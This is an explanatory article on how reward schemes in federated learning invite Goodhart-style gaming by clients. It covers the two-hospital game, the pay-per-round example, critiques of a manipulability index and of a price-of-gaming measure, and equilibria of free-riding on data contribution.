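# Goodhart Distortion of Data Contribution in Federated Learning Incentive Schemes

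## Federated learning, payment for data, and Goodhart's law

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals, banks or car makers. A central server sends the model to the clients, each client trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 for mobile devices, and Google uses it in its Gboard phone keyboard. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other small devices, and there can be as many as ten billion of them. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100.

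Taking part uses a client's resources, so researchers have proposed many schemes that reward clients for it. A server can only reward what it can observe, such as the number of rounds a client joins, the number of samples it reports using, or a test score. The quantity it rewards is the rewarded measure. The server's objective is different, usually a model with low error on some target population. A Goodhart distortion is a change in behaviour that raises or maintains the rewarded measure while harming the server's objective. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which began as an aside about monetary policy.

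### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced along with the term "federated learning". Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters). Each selected client then runs gradient descent on its own data: it takes a small batch of examples, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch, and repeats this for one or more passes through its dataset. Client i ends up with its own version of the parameters, $w_i$, and sends it back. The server takes a weighted average,

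$$w_{new} = \sum_i \frac{N_i}{\sum_j N_j}\, w_i$$

where $N_i$ is client i's sample count and the sums run over the clients in the round. If one client trains on 600 samples and another on 200, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The averaged model goes out to the next selection of clients and the process repeats, for 500 to 10,000 rounds in a typical phone application.

These weights make sense because, if every client takes a single gradient step using all of its data, the weighted average exactly equals one step on the pooled data, so a sample counts the same whichever client holds it. With many local steps the equality no longer holds exactly, but McMahan and colleagues found that the method still worked well when clients' data differed in kind and amount, and that it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than the single-step version. However, the weights serve the server's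 objective only if the counts are true and the pooled data resemble the target population, and the server cannot easily check either condition.

The server is badly placed to judge a client's contribution because the raw data never leave the client. This is the method's main attraction, since what people type on a phone includes passwords and private messages, and companies and hospitals may face legal or confidentiality constraints that rule out sharing records at all. The server does receive the updates, and these can reveal private information. McMahan and colleagues note that in a simple word-count model, a client's gradient can reveal exactly which words the user entered. Many systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. This also removes most of the evidence the server might have used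 to judge an individual client. Phones are even harder to judge because the server has no identifiers for them and each phone will probably take part only once in a given task, so the server has no track record to consult.

### What contributing costs and what clients get for it

*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) assumes a fixed cost per data point, so m points cost client i $c_i m$. Its main example is autonomous driving, where somebody has to drive the car to collect data. The cost can also include labelling by employees or crowd workers, and the privacy a client gives up by revealing the data. Training also uses computing time, energy and bandwidth. For phones, designers keep these costs near zero by letting a device join only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, but organisations have no equivalent option.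 *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) adds that the benefits are delayed, uncertain and shared by everybody, so a hospital with excellent records may see little reason to spend money improving a model for partners with poor ones.

The simplest reward is the shared model itself. In standard practice, every client receives the same final model regardless of its contribution, so a client can free-ride by using the model while contributing little or nothing. A server can instead give larger contributors better models by training smaller contributors' copies on only part of the data or adding noise to those copies.

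The server can also reward clients with money. It can pay a flat amount per round joined or per sample used, though a client paid per sample usually reports its own sample count. Or the server can divide a fixed budget $R$ so that client $i$ receives $R\,x_i/\sum_j x_j$, where $x_i$ is its measured contribution. *CoSIFL* (2025) cites a scheme of this family, a Tullock contest, in which rewards depend on relative contributions. Because the budget is fixed, inflating one client's measured contribution reduces the other clients' pay.

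Pay by score is meant to tie payment more closely to the server's goal. The server scores each update, for instance by how much it reduces the training loss or improves accuracy on a test set that the server holds. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya give the example of a smart contract, a program that pays out automatically, which splits 100 tokens among participants whose updates raise validation accuracy by at least 2%. Under that rule, a client whose update raises accuracy by 1.9% earns nothing, so it has a strong motive to gain another 0.1%, whether or not the extra gain is useful.

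Most proposed schemes pay money, but *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) argues that clients, especially organisations, often care more about getting a better model than about being paid. Unlike a client that only collects cash, a client that will use the final model bears part of the damage if it games the measure.

### Two hospitals and a server

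Economists would call this a principal–agent problem. A principal sets the terms, and agents act on them, knowing or doing things that the principal cannot observe. In Karimireddy and colleagues' model, the server is the principal and the clients are the agents. The server publishes a mechanism, a rule that maps contributions or reports to rewards. The clients then decide how much data to produce, and the server rewards them according to the rule. Clients cannot bargain over the rule, but they can decline to participate.

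Suppose two hospitals, A and B, can each label one batch of scans. Labelling costs A 4 units and B 5. A model trained on one batch is worth 6 to each hospital, and a model trained on both is worth 9. If neither hospital labels a batch, there is no model. Under the simplest mechanism, both hospitals get the shared model whether or not they contribute data, and their payoffs (A's first) are as follows.

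| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 5, 4 | 2, 6 |
| A does not | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

A is better off holding back if B contributes (6 against 5) and contributing if B holds back (2 against 0). The same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no client gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two, and in each exactly one hospital labels its batch. The hospitals' combined payoff is then 8 or 7, when it could have been 9. With many clients the result can be far worse, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that almost nobody contributes.

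Both equilibria still satisfy individual rationality, meaning no client does worse by joining than by training alone. Hospital A would get 2 by training alone and hospital B would get 1, and each gets at least that much in either equilibrium. This is a weak condition, because a mechanism can satisfy it and still leave most of the possible benefit unrealised.

Now let the server pay 3 for every batch that a hospital reports. If reports are honest, both hospitals label their scans. When B contributes, A gets 8 by contributing and 6 by holding back. When A contributes, B gets 7 by contributing and 6 by holding back. Each hospital also prefers to contribute when the other doesn't. But the server can observe only the report. If A contributes and B reports a batch without labeling anything, B gets 6 + 3 = 9 instead of 7. Once both hospitals claim the payment whether or not they label, the payment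 no longer affects that decision. The payoffs are those in the table above with 3 added to every entry, so the server pays for two batches and gets one.

Federated averaging makes this worse. B has to send something back, and the easiest option is the model it just received, which Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya call plain free-riding. B's false count gives that unchanged copy half the weight in the average, so the new model moves only half as far as A's training would have taken it.

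A mechanism is strategyproof if no client ever gains by misreporting, whatever the others do. Payment per reported batch fails this test, but strategyproof rules exist for some kinds of report. Suppose the server wants a single batch, pays only in money, and asks each hospital for its cost. It buys from the lower bidder and pays the higher bid. A bids its cost of 4, wins, and receives B's bid of 5. If A bid more, it would either receive the same 5 or lose a profitable sale. B could only win by bidding below 4, and would then receive 4 for work that costs it 5. This is the simplest case of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya list among the auctions that researchers use in federated learning. The mechanism makes the reported cost truthful, but it gives the server no information about whether A labelled the scans with any care.

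Karimireddy and colleagues avoid that difficulty by assuming that each client transmits its data points and that all points come from the same distribution. The server can therefore count the points and treat them as equally valuable. In federated averaging, the server does not receive the data points, and they may not come from the same distribution.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. Each country tended to target the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted. The law first appeared in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, according to a bibliography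 from the Reserve Bank of Australia. The paper, which Goodhart reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), is about Britain's troubled experience with a new system of monetary control after 1971. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

Goodhart meant this as a throwaway line, based on only limited observation. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement. The original is narrower. It concerns a statistical relationship that fails under pressure and doesn't address whether anybody cheated. Goodhart later added that authorities who set a target like to show that they have met it, and so may overlook manipulation. The operator of a federated system who has to report high participation is in much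 the same position.

The relationship between a metric and the goal it stands in for can collapse for several reasons. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants by cause, using G for the true goal and M for the metric.

The regressional variant can arise from noise alone. Suppose M equals the goal G plus a random error. Cases selected for a high M will tend to have both a high G and a large error, so their G will on average be lower than M. If a server scores updates on a small test set and rewards the top tenth, some of the winners were lucky. When goal and error are independent, normally distributed around zero and have the same variance, the expected value of G is half of M. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest to beat, because one can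 discount for it using Bayes' rule. Both are right, because the server can reduce high scores by the expected amount of luck but can't tell which clients were lucky. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect for normally distributed errors. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M, so picking the very highest scorers is counterproductive.

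In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that under-reads wind speed above its design tolerance, which changes the relationship between readings and storm damage at the top of the scale. In federated learning, a server's operator might find that phones with more text produce better keyboard models, and then select only the phones with the longest histories. These could be shared devices or automated accounts, which the earlier finding did not cover.

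In the causal variant, an intervention by whoever is in charge breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose clients that join many rounds tend to send useful updates, because both things come from having a well-run data department. If the server orders every client to join more rounds and they do exactly that, the count will rise but the data departments will be no better run.

Only the adversarial variant needs a strategic agent, someone other than the regulator who has their own goals. Sometimes the agent already has a conflicting goal and exploits the metric to pursue it. In other cases the regulator creates the motive by attaching a reward to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect, after the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In their notation, the agent's goal changes from $G_A$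 to $G_A + M$, its original goal plus the metric. Any scheme that pays clients according to a metric is designed to change their goals in this way.

The adversarial variant works through the other three. An agent can add noise to the metric, push it into an extreme range, or manipulate its causes directly, as B did with its false count. So if the rewarded measure drifts away from model error, the drift alone does not show that clients are gaming the measure. A test for gaming has to examine how clients' behaviour responds to the reward.

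## What counts as a Goodhart distortion of data contribution

In each round, a client chooses whether to join, how much data to train on, which data to train on, and what to report to the server. Let M be the rewarded measure and W the server's objective, where a higher W means a better model for the target population. W excludes the clients' costs and payments. All four choices can make M diverge from W, but in different ways, so a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, if the server could verify every sample count, clients could no longer inflate their counts, but they could still train on the cheapest data available.

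### The four choices

*Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (Yi, Niu and Wei, 2025) studies clients that choose between joining the shared training and training alone, both as a one-off decision and as a repeated one. A server that rewards joining will probably track the number of participants, which counts every client equally regardless of the data it contributes. Suppose 10 city hospitals and 10 rural ones take part, and the server stops covering each hospital's costs and pays a flat fee instead. Fifteen more city hospitals join because the fee exceeds their costs, and seven rural hospitals leave because it doesn't cover theirs. Participation rises from 20 to 28 hospitals, but the model loses most of its rural data. If the model is meant to work in rural hospitals, W falls.

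*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) models clients that choose only the size of their datasets, each weighing its payoff against its cost. It does not model the quality of individual samples. If M counts rounds, a client can cut its data without affecting M. Counting samples fixes this, but another problem remains because federated averaging weights clients by sample count. A client that adds a lot of genuine data pulls the trained model towards its own population, which may move it away from the target.

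Which data a client uses matters because samples differ in value. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, model this by letting a client's benefit depend on who supplies each sample as well as on the number of samples. A thousand scans of a rare condition add as much to a sample count as a thousand scans of a common one. If the server already has plenty of common scans, the rare ones are worth far more to it, but a client rewarded by sample count will supply whichever scans are cheaper to collect.

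A client's report includes both its sample count and the update it sends back. Hospital B inflated its count, but clients can also alter the update, and they may want to even if nobody pays them. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that when clients' data differ, a client can sometimes benefit by modifying its update, and that this can make the model worse.

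A simple model that estimates a single average shows why. Client A's data average 0, client B's average 10, and the server's target is the overall average, 5. If A wants an estimate that suits its own data, it can report −10, which brings the average of the two reports to 0. B can respond by reporting 30, which raises the average to 10. A then reports −30, and so on. No pair of reports satisfies both clients, so without a limit on what they can send, the reports move further and further from the data.

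### Full attendance with very little data

Suppose a server pays 1 per round, joining costs a client 0.1, and each sample it trains on costs 0.01. A client that joins with m samples earns

$$1 - 0.1 - 0.01m = 0.9 - 0.01m$$

and a client that stays out earns 0. Joining with 10 samples therefore earns 0.8, while joining with 90 earns nothing. If the server accepts any update trained on at least 10 samples, every client that cares only about the money will join and use exactly 10. With 100 clients, attendance is 100% and the server gets 1,000 samples. For the same money it could have had 9,000, because the clients would still break even at 90 samples each.

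Whether the server has lost data depends on the baseline. Without the fee, these clients would not have participated, so the fee has gained the server 10 samples from each of them. Compared with full participation at 90 samples each, the server has lost eight-ninths of the data, while M is unchanged. The problem is that the fee rewards participation but gives clients no reason to contribute data. It does not make them cut their data, because leaving out a sample saves 0.01 with or without the fee.

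Suppose that before clients were paid a fee for attending, only those with a use for the model joined, and they trained on 90 samples because it suited them. Attendance was then a good guide to the amount of data. The fee brings in clients that have no use for the model, so attendance stops being a good guide, and an operator could easily miss the change. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

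If clients have a limited budget for effort, paying them a fee per round can also reduce the amount of data they contribute. Suppose a phone has 1 unit of effort a day. It can use that unit on one round with 90 samples, or on five rounds with 10 samples each, at 0.2 units per round. At a fee of 1 per round, the phone earns 1 for the large round and 5 for the five small ones. If it switches to small rounds, its attendance rises fivefold, while the samples it uses fall from 90 to 50, or to 10 different samples if it trains on the same ones each time.

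### A formal definition of gaming

Kim, Jeong and Oh (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, propose definitions general enough to cover all four choices. A client's strategy in their model consists of its decisions about joining, local training and reporting. The server sets a policy, π, which fixes how it evaluates, rewards and audits clients and what it tells them. A profile σ lists the strategies of all the clients. If client i switches from $\sigma_i$ to $\sigma_i'$ while the other clients (written $\sigma_{-i}$) carry on as before, the measure and the objective change by

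$$\Delta M_i = M(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - M(\sigma), \qquad \Delta W_i = W(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - W(\sigma).$$

The switch is a gaming deviation if $\Delta M_i > 0$ and $\Delta W_i \le 0$. It is strongly gaming if $\Delta W_i < 0$. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* similarly distinguishes a weak form of the law, where pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful.

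Kim and colleagues' definition differs from that of a Goodhart distortion, which requires harm to W but allows M to stay level.

| | W falls | W stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| M rises | Strongly gaming, and a Goodhart distortion | Gaming only |
| M stays the same | Goodhart distortion only | Neither |

The difference matters in the pay-per-round example, where a client that already attends every round can cut its data from 90 samples to 10 without changing M. Kim and colleagues' definition does not count this as gaming. Many rewarded measures have a ceiling. Attendance cannot exceed 100%, and a client that has passed a quality threshold gains nothing by passing it by a wider margin. Once clients reach the ceiling, the natural way to increase profit is to spend less on whatever the measure leaves out, and a definition that requires M to rise excludes this.

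Allowing M to stay level makes the definition too broad, because many harmless or accidental changes leave M where it was. If a hospital's scanner develops a fault, W may fall while attendance holds steady, even though nobody has responded to an incentive. The stricter definition can also count accidents, because M is the aggregate metric and the definition does not require the switch to benefit the client that makes it. A programming error that raised the test score and damaged the model would count as strongly gaming. To identify strategic behaviour, both definitions must also require that the client gains from the change under the reward rule in force. Cutting data from 90 samples to 10 meets this condition because the client earns 0.8 more, but the faulty scanner and the programming error do not.

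### The manipulability index

To measure how much room a policy leaves for gaming, Kim and colleagues define a manipulability index. At a given profile it is

$$\mathcal{M}(\sigma;\pi) = \sup_{i,\,\sigma_i'} \frac{[\Delta M_i]_+}{[\Delta W_i]_+ + \varepsilon}$$

where $[x]_+$ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. The supremum (sup) picks out the client and the switch that make the ratio largest. The index for the whole policy is the largest value over some chosen class of profiles, such as the equilibria. A low index is supposed to mean that clients can raise the metric only by also raising welfare, and a high one that the metric can move a long way while welfare barely moves.

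Kim and colleagues state that if the index is zero, the best possible case, then every deviation that raises M also raises W, so there are no gaming deviations. This is true only vacuously, because when the index is zero, nobody can raise M at all, by honest work or otherwise. The denominator is always positive, so the ratio can be zero for every deviation only if $[\Delta M_i]_+$ is zero for every deviation.

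The pay-per-round scheme produces this case. At the equilibrium, every client attends and uses 10 samples. Attendance is at its maximum, so no deviation can raise it and the index is exactly zero. This is the best possible score, even though the server gets only a ninth of the data it could have had.

A perfectly aligned metric gets a worse score. Suppose M equals W, so that gaming is impossible, and some client could raise both by 0.2. With ε = 0.001, the ratio is 0.2/0.201, or about 0.995. The index of a perfect metric is therefore close to 1 wherever clients still have substantial room to improve the model, and it reaches zero only where no client can improve it. The index also depends on the units of M, so if the server halves the scale of M and changes nothing else, the index halves too.

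For pure gaming, the value depends mostly on ε. Suppose a client can raise M by 0.05 with no effect on W. The ratio is 5 if ε = 0.01 and 500 if ε = 0.0001, and Kim and colleagues give no principle for choosing between them. The choice can change which of two policies looks worse. If the only notable deviation under another policy raises M by 0.5 and W by 0.01, its ratio is 25 with the larger ε, compared with 5 for the first policy, but about 50 with the smaller ε, compared with 500. The index also doesn't measure the size of the damage, because $[\Delta W_i]_+$ is zero whether welfare stays the same or collapses.

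The largest increase in M that any client can achieve without increasing W is a simpler quantity that avoids most of these problems. It is zero exactly when no gaming deviation exists, it needs no ε, and a perfectly aligned metric scores zero everywhere. Kim and colleagues come close to it when they discuss estimation, suggesting that operators search past incidents for the largest rise in the metric with "negligible or negative welfare changes" and treat that rise as a lower bound on the index. But the simpler quantity would still be zero for the pay-per-round scheme. To cover such cases, an operator also needs to ask how far W can fall when a client makes a profitable change that does not lower M.

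### The price of gaming

The manipulability index is about what clients could do. The price of gaming is the share of welfare lost when they actually do it:

$$\mathrm{PoG}(\pi) = \frac{W(\sigma^{align}) - W(\sigma^{game})}{W(\sigma^{align})}$$

$\sigma^{game}$ is an equilibrium in which clients may use any strategy, including manipulation. Kim and colleagues define the benchmark $\sigma^{align}$ as the best outcome achievable when clients are limited to actions that don't involve gaming, such as truthful reporting and genuine effort. A price of 0 means that gaming destroys no value, and a price near 1 means that it destroys nearly all of it.

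This benchmark makes the price hard to interpret because it compares an ideal outcome with a selfish one, and clients can be selfish without gaming anything. In the example of the two hospitals, only one labels its scans when there are no payments. If W is the model's value to a hospital, welfare is 6 instead of 9 and the formula gives a third, although there is no rewarded measure to game. The formula also gives a third when the server pays per reported batch and one hospital makes a false claim. Only the second loss comes from gaming, since both hospitals would have labelled their scans with honest reports. Isolating the effect of gaming requires comparing the equilibrium where clients can manipulate the measure with the one where equally selfish clients cannot.

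The price also depends on what W includes. If W is the hospitals' combined payoff, counting labelling costs but not the server's payments, welfare falls from 9 to 8 when only A labels, and the price is a ninth. The choice of zero point also changes the price. If gaming lowers a model's accuracy on a yes-or-no question from 90% to 81%, the price is 10%. Since random guessing would be right half the time, one could reasonably measure accuracy above 50% instead. Welfare then falls from 40 points to 31, and the price is 22.5%.

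According to Kim and colleagues, the price lies between 0 and 1 as long as welfare under gaming isn't negative. But their image-classification experiments include prices of about −0.32 and −0.10, which they take as a sign that the reference run was poor. That explanation is plausible, but it means the benchmark in those experiments was not the best achievable outcome, so the experimental price is not the same quantity as the defined price.

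A further proposition states that a policy with lower manipulability has a lower worst-case price of gaming, apart from a residual term. That term may be large, as the pay-per-round scheme shows. The scheme's manipulability index is zero at full attendance whether clients use 90 samples or 10, so no policy is less manipulable by this standard, yet the drop from 90 samples to 10 may greatly harm the server. The proof does not rule this out, because it derives an upper bound on the price and then treats that bound as the price itself. Reducing the index therefore may not reduce the damage.

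### Free-riding, hidden information, honest differences and sabotage

Free-riding concerns who bears the cost of the shared model, and it can occur without any rewarded measure. *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (2023) describes equilibria in which some clients contribute far fewer data points than others. This results from a difference in the diversity of the clients' data in one example and from a difference in cost in another, where the client with the more expensive data contributes nothing. The paper calls these equilibria unfair but the mechanism that produces them efficient. If one client can cheaply supply all the data the model needs, the server may not be harmed when the others contribute nothing.

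Economists call it moral hazard when someone accepts terms and then takes actions the other side cannot see. The pay-per-round clients fit this definition if the server cannot tell how much data they use. But a Goodhart distortion can occur even when data use is visible. If the rule sets a payment of 1 per round, the server owes it even when it can see that every client is using 10 samples, and the clients still have no reason to use more.

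Adverse selection arises because clients know how good their data are before they join and the server doesn't. A single fee therefore tends to attract clients whose data are cheap to produce and put off those whose data are expensive. This can happen without any client changing how it trains. It becomes a Goodhart distortion when the headcount holds steady while the mix of clients gets worse, as happened when the rural hospitals left. A general exodus is different because M and W fall together, so an operator who watches attendance will notice. Such an exodus can occur in Kim and colleagues' model of participation, where a client joins only if its expected gain exceeds a private threshold. The gain depends on how many clients took part in the previous round, so a small drop in attendance can set off a much larger one.

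Honest heterogeneity is the easiest of these to mistake for gaming. A rural hospital may send an update that looks nothing like the others and lowers the score on a test set of city patients because its own patients are different. In the averaging example, a report of −10 could come from client A trying to shift the result or from a client whose data really do average −10. Changing the reward or the averaging rule can help tell them apart. A client that was reporting strategically will generally change its report, while an honest client will keep sending the update its data produce. The test is imperfect because an honest client might respond to lower pay by using less data, which would also change its update.

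Saboteurs, such as a competitor that joins to damage the model, want W to fall. They may keep M high to avoid detection, in which case their behaviour matches the definition of strongly gaming. Their motive differs from a gaming client's, because they would still have a reason to continue if the server stopped rewarding M.

### Under-contribution when the model is the only reward

Karimireddy and colleagues show that almost nobody contributes data to a freely shared model. More exactly, the total amount of data at equilibrium is no more than the client with the lowest collection cost would have collected alone. It is debatable whether this is an instance of Goodhart's law.

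One can argue that under-contribution isn't a Goodhart distortion, because no client is pursuing a measure. The clients' reward is the accuracy of the shared model, which is roughly what the server wants too, so M and W are the same thing and a client that cuts its data lowers both. Better monitoring would not fix the shortfall by itself, because even if the server could inspect every sample, each client would still bear the whole burden of providing its data and get only part of the benefit. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives some support to this view by treating coordination failures as a separate category from adversarial misalignment and input spoofing.

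On the other hand, Manheim includes coordination failures in a catalogue of problems related to Goodhart's law, and Goodhart's original wording requires only a regularity that collapses when somebody uses it for control. Suppose ten car makers with equal costs each collect 1,000 data points when they train alone. A regulator might assume that ten companies will supply 10,000 points and order them to share. By Karimireddy and colleagues' result, the total after the order would be only 1,000, since no company has a reason to add to a pool that already meets its needs. The number of companies would no longer predict the amount of data once the regulator had acted on it. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that naive data-sharing laws would have no effect. *FACT or Fiction* (2024) similarly argues that individual clients have an incentive to use fewer samples once they join, because they also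 benefit from everyone else's.

Even so, the example fits only the weak form of the law. Each company's model used 1,000 points both before and after the order, so the policy is useless but does not harm the models.

*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) identifies rewarding all clients directly by the model's accuracy as the underlying cause of free-riding, and proposes a scoring function instead. The shared model's accuracy was a bad measure of any one client's contribution even before it was used to set rewards, so this is not the collapse of a statistical regularity that Goodhart's law describes.

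The argument against calling it Goodhart's law is the stronger one when everyone gets the model unconditionally. Many systems, however, give the model only to clients that take part. Joining is then a rewarded measure, and a client that joins with as little data as possible is doing the same thing as the client in the pay-per-round example, except that its reward is the model instead of a fee. The distinction affects what a server can do about the shortfall. A server that already rewards a count can look for a better measure, but one that gives the model to everyone has to start rewarding contribution, which gives clients a measure to game.

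## Why clients contribute less than the group needs

With a freely shared model, the clients together collect no more data than the client with the lowest data-collection cost would have collected alone. Karimireddy and colleagues derive this result by first considering a single client working alone.

### What one client collects alone

A client's utility is the accuracy of its model minus the cost of its data:

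$$u(m) = a(m) - c\,m$$

Here $a(m)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on $m$ samples, and $c$ is the cost of one sample, measured in the same units as accuracy. If $c$ is 0.000001, then 10,000 samples cost as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth. Each extra sample helps, but by less than the one before. For their calculations Karimireddy and colleagues use

$$a(m) = a_{opt} - 2\sqrt{k/m}$$

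and set accuracy to zero wherever the formula would be negative. $a_{opt}$ is the accuracy that unlimited data would give, and a larger $k$ means a harder problem. The formula is a simplified version of a standard guarantee from learning theory, so it has roughly the right shape but doesn't describe any particular model.

A client working alone should keep collecting until the next sample adds only as much accuracy as it costs. The next sample adds $\sqrt{k}/m^{3/2}$. Setting this equal to $c$ gives the client's best amount of data and the utility it ends up with:

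$$m^* = k^{1/3}c^{-2/3}, \qquad u(m^*) = a_{opt} - 3(kc)^{1/3}$$

With $a_{opt}$ = 0.95, $k$ = 1 and $c$ = 0.000001, the client collects 10,000 samples and gets an accuracy of 0.930. The data cost it 0.01, which leaves a utility of 0.92.

A harder problem makes the client collect more data, but only up to a point. Once $3(kc)^{1/3}$ exceeds $a_{opt}$, even the best amount of data costs more than the model is worth, and the client collects nothing. The highest cost at which the client will collect data is therefore $a_{opt}^3/(27k)$. Karimireddy and colleagues give this limit as $a_{opt}^3/(3k)$, which does not follow from their own utility formula, though their theorems don't depend on the error. With $k = 1$, their limit is about 0.29 per sample, but a client paying 0.1 would end up with a utility of −0.44. The correct limit is about 0.03.

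### Ten clients and one shared model

Now suppose ten such clients pool their data and each receives the model trained on the pool. One client pays 0.000001 per sample, and the other nine pay very slightly more. Each client's accuracy depends on the total number of samples, but each still pays only for its own.

Suppose the client with the lowest cost per sample has collected the 10,000 samples it would collect alone, and the other nine clients have collected none. One more sample would raise everyone's accuracy by 0.000001, which is less than it would cost any of the nine to collect it, so they add nothing. The lowest-cost client has no reason to change either, because with nobody else contributing it faces the same decision as when it was alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

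This is also the only equilibrium. If a more expensive client were contributing, it would stop when the next sample was worth exactly its own cost. That sample would be worth more than it costs the cheapest client, which would therefore want to add data. So only the cheapest client can contribute in equilibrium, and the group ends up with 10,000 samples.

The group's loss is the shortfall in its joint utility, which is the sum of the ten clients' utilities and excludes the server and anyone else who uses the model. Joint utility is highest at about 46,400 samples, where the next sample's value to all ten clients together equals its cost.

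| | Total samples | Accuracy | Joint utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client trains alone | 100,000 | 0.930 | 9.20 |
| Free sharing, at equilibrium | 10,000 | 0.930 | 9.29 |
| Joint optimum | 46,400 | 0.941 | 9.36 |
| Free sharing, if nobody cut back | 100,000 | 0.944 | 9.34 |

Karimireddy and colleagues call this catastrophic free-riding. The term fits the amount of data, which falls by nine-tenths when the clients start sharing. But the clients are better off than they were on their own, because nine of them get the same model as before without contributing any data. Their joint utility is less than 1% below the best possible.

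The shortfall matters more to a server whose only objective is low error. In this example, no amount of data can remove the last 5 percentage points of error. Of the error that data can remove, 2 points remain at the equilibrium, compared with 0.9 at the joint optimum. The shortfall in data also grows with the number of clients. With $n$ clients, the joint optimum is $n^{2/3}$ times the amount the cheapest client would collect alone, so a thousand clients should collect a hundred times as much data as they do at the equilibrium.

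The clients would all gain from an agreement to split the 46,400 samples equally. Each would collect about 4,640, less than half of what it would have collected alone, and would get a utility of 0.936. Even a free-rider at the equilibrium gets only 0.930. But a client that breaks the agreement saves 0.0046 in costs and loses only 0.0005 in accuracy.

*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same kind of utility and traces the problem to timing. Once data exist, copying them costs nothing, so the group does best by giving everyone access. But clients decide how much to collect before any data exist. The paper proposes that clients agree beforehand how much access each will get in return for what it collects. Karimireddy and colleagues' similar remedy gives better models to clients that contribute more.

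The result also relies on every client valuing accuracy equally. A client that earns ten times as much from each point of accuracy will behave like one whose data cost a tenth as much. The sole contributor could then be a large company with expensive data and much to gain, while a small company with cheap data free-rides.

The clients also choose only once. If the same hospitals train together every year, each can threaten to stop contributing if another does. Kim and colleagues point to earlier work in which such punishment strategies deter free-riding. These strategies seem more plausible among ten hospitals than among a million phones.

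### Problems that no client can afford alone

Free-riding does far more damage when the problem is harder. Let $k$ be 1,000 and the cost per sample about 0.00004. A client working alone would do best with around 8,550 samples, but these would cost 0.342 and give an accuracy of only 0.266. That is a net loss of 0.076, so the client doesn't start the project.

Ten clients acting together could collect 39,700 samples, reach an accuracy of 0.633 and share a joint utility of 4.74. Solving problems like this is one of the main reasons for federated learning. With free sharing, however, the clients collect nothing. As before, only the client with the lowest collection cost could contribute at an equilibrium, and it isn't willing to collect the whole dataset alone. Free-riding therefore loses the clients all of the utility they could have had, compared with less than 1% in the easy problem.

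Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that collecting nothing is the only possible equilibrium in such cases. That is correct if one client has a strictly lower cost than the rest, but not if their costs are exactly equal. Suppose ten clients with identical costs collect 855 samples each. Each has a utility of 0.232, which would fall to 0.229 if it stopped collecting, so no client gains by stopping. No client gains by adding data either, because with 8,550 samples already in the pool, the next one would benefit the client collecting it only by as much as it costs. This equilibrium is very fragile. If one client's cost falls slightly, the others cut back and leave it to make up the difference, until it is collecting nearly all the data and stops too.

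### When it matters whose data it is

The analysis so far has assumed that a sample is worth the same whoever supplies it. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant limitation, and Procaccia and colleagues tested the assumption on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters grouped by writer. They trained classifiers on different mixtures of samples from the two writers with the most samples, running each mixture 100 times. At every training set size, the classifiers did better on the first writer's characters when a larger share of the training samples came from that writer. Adding samples from either writer improved performance on both writers' characters.

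Other clients' data are an imperfect substitute for a client's own. This should limit free-riding, since a client with unusual data can't get what it needs from the pool. But it also means the group may depend on one client, which may have little reason to help.

*One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model that researchers now use to study why clients contribute too little. Each client has an accuracy target on its own kind of data and wants to reach it with as few samples as possible. It gains nothing from accuracy beyond the target. A set of contributions is stable if it meets every client's target and no client could cut its own contribution without missing its target.

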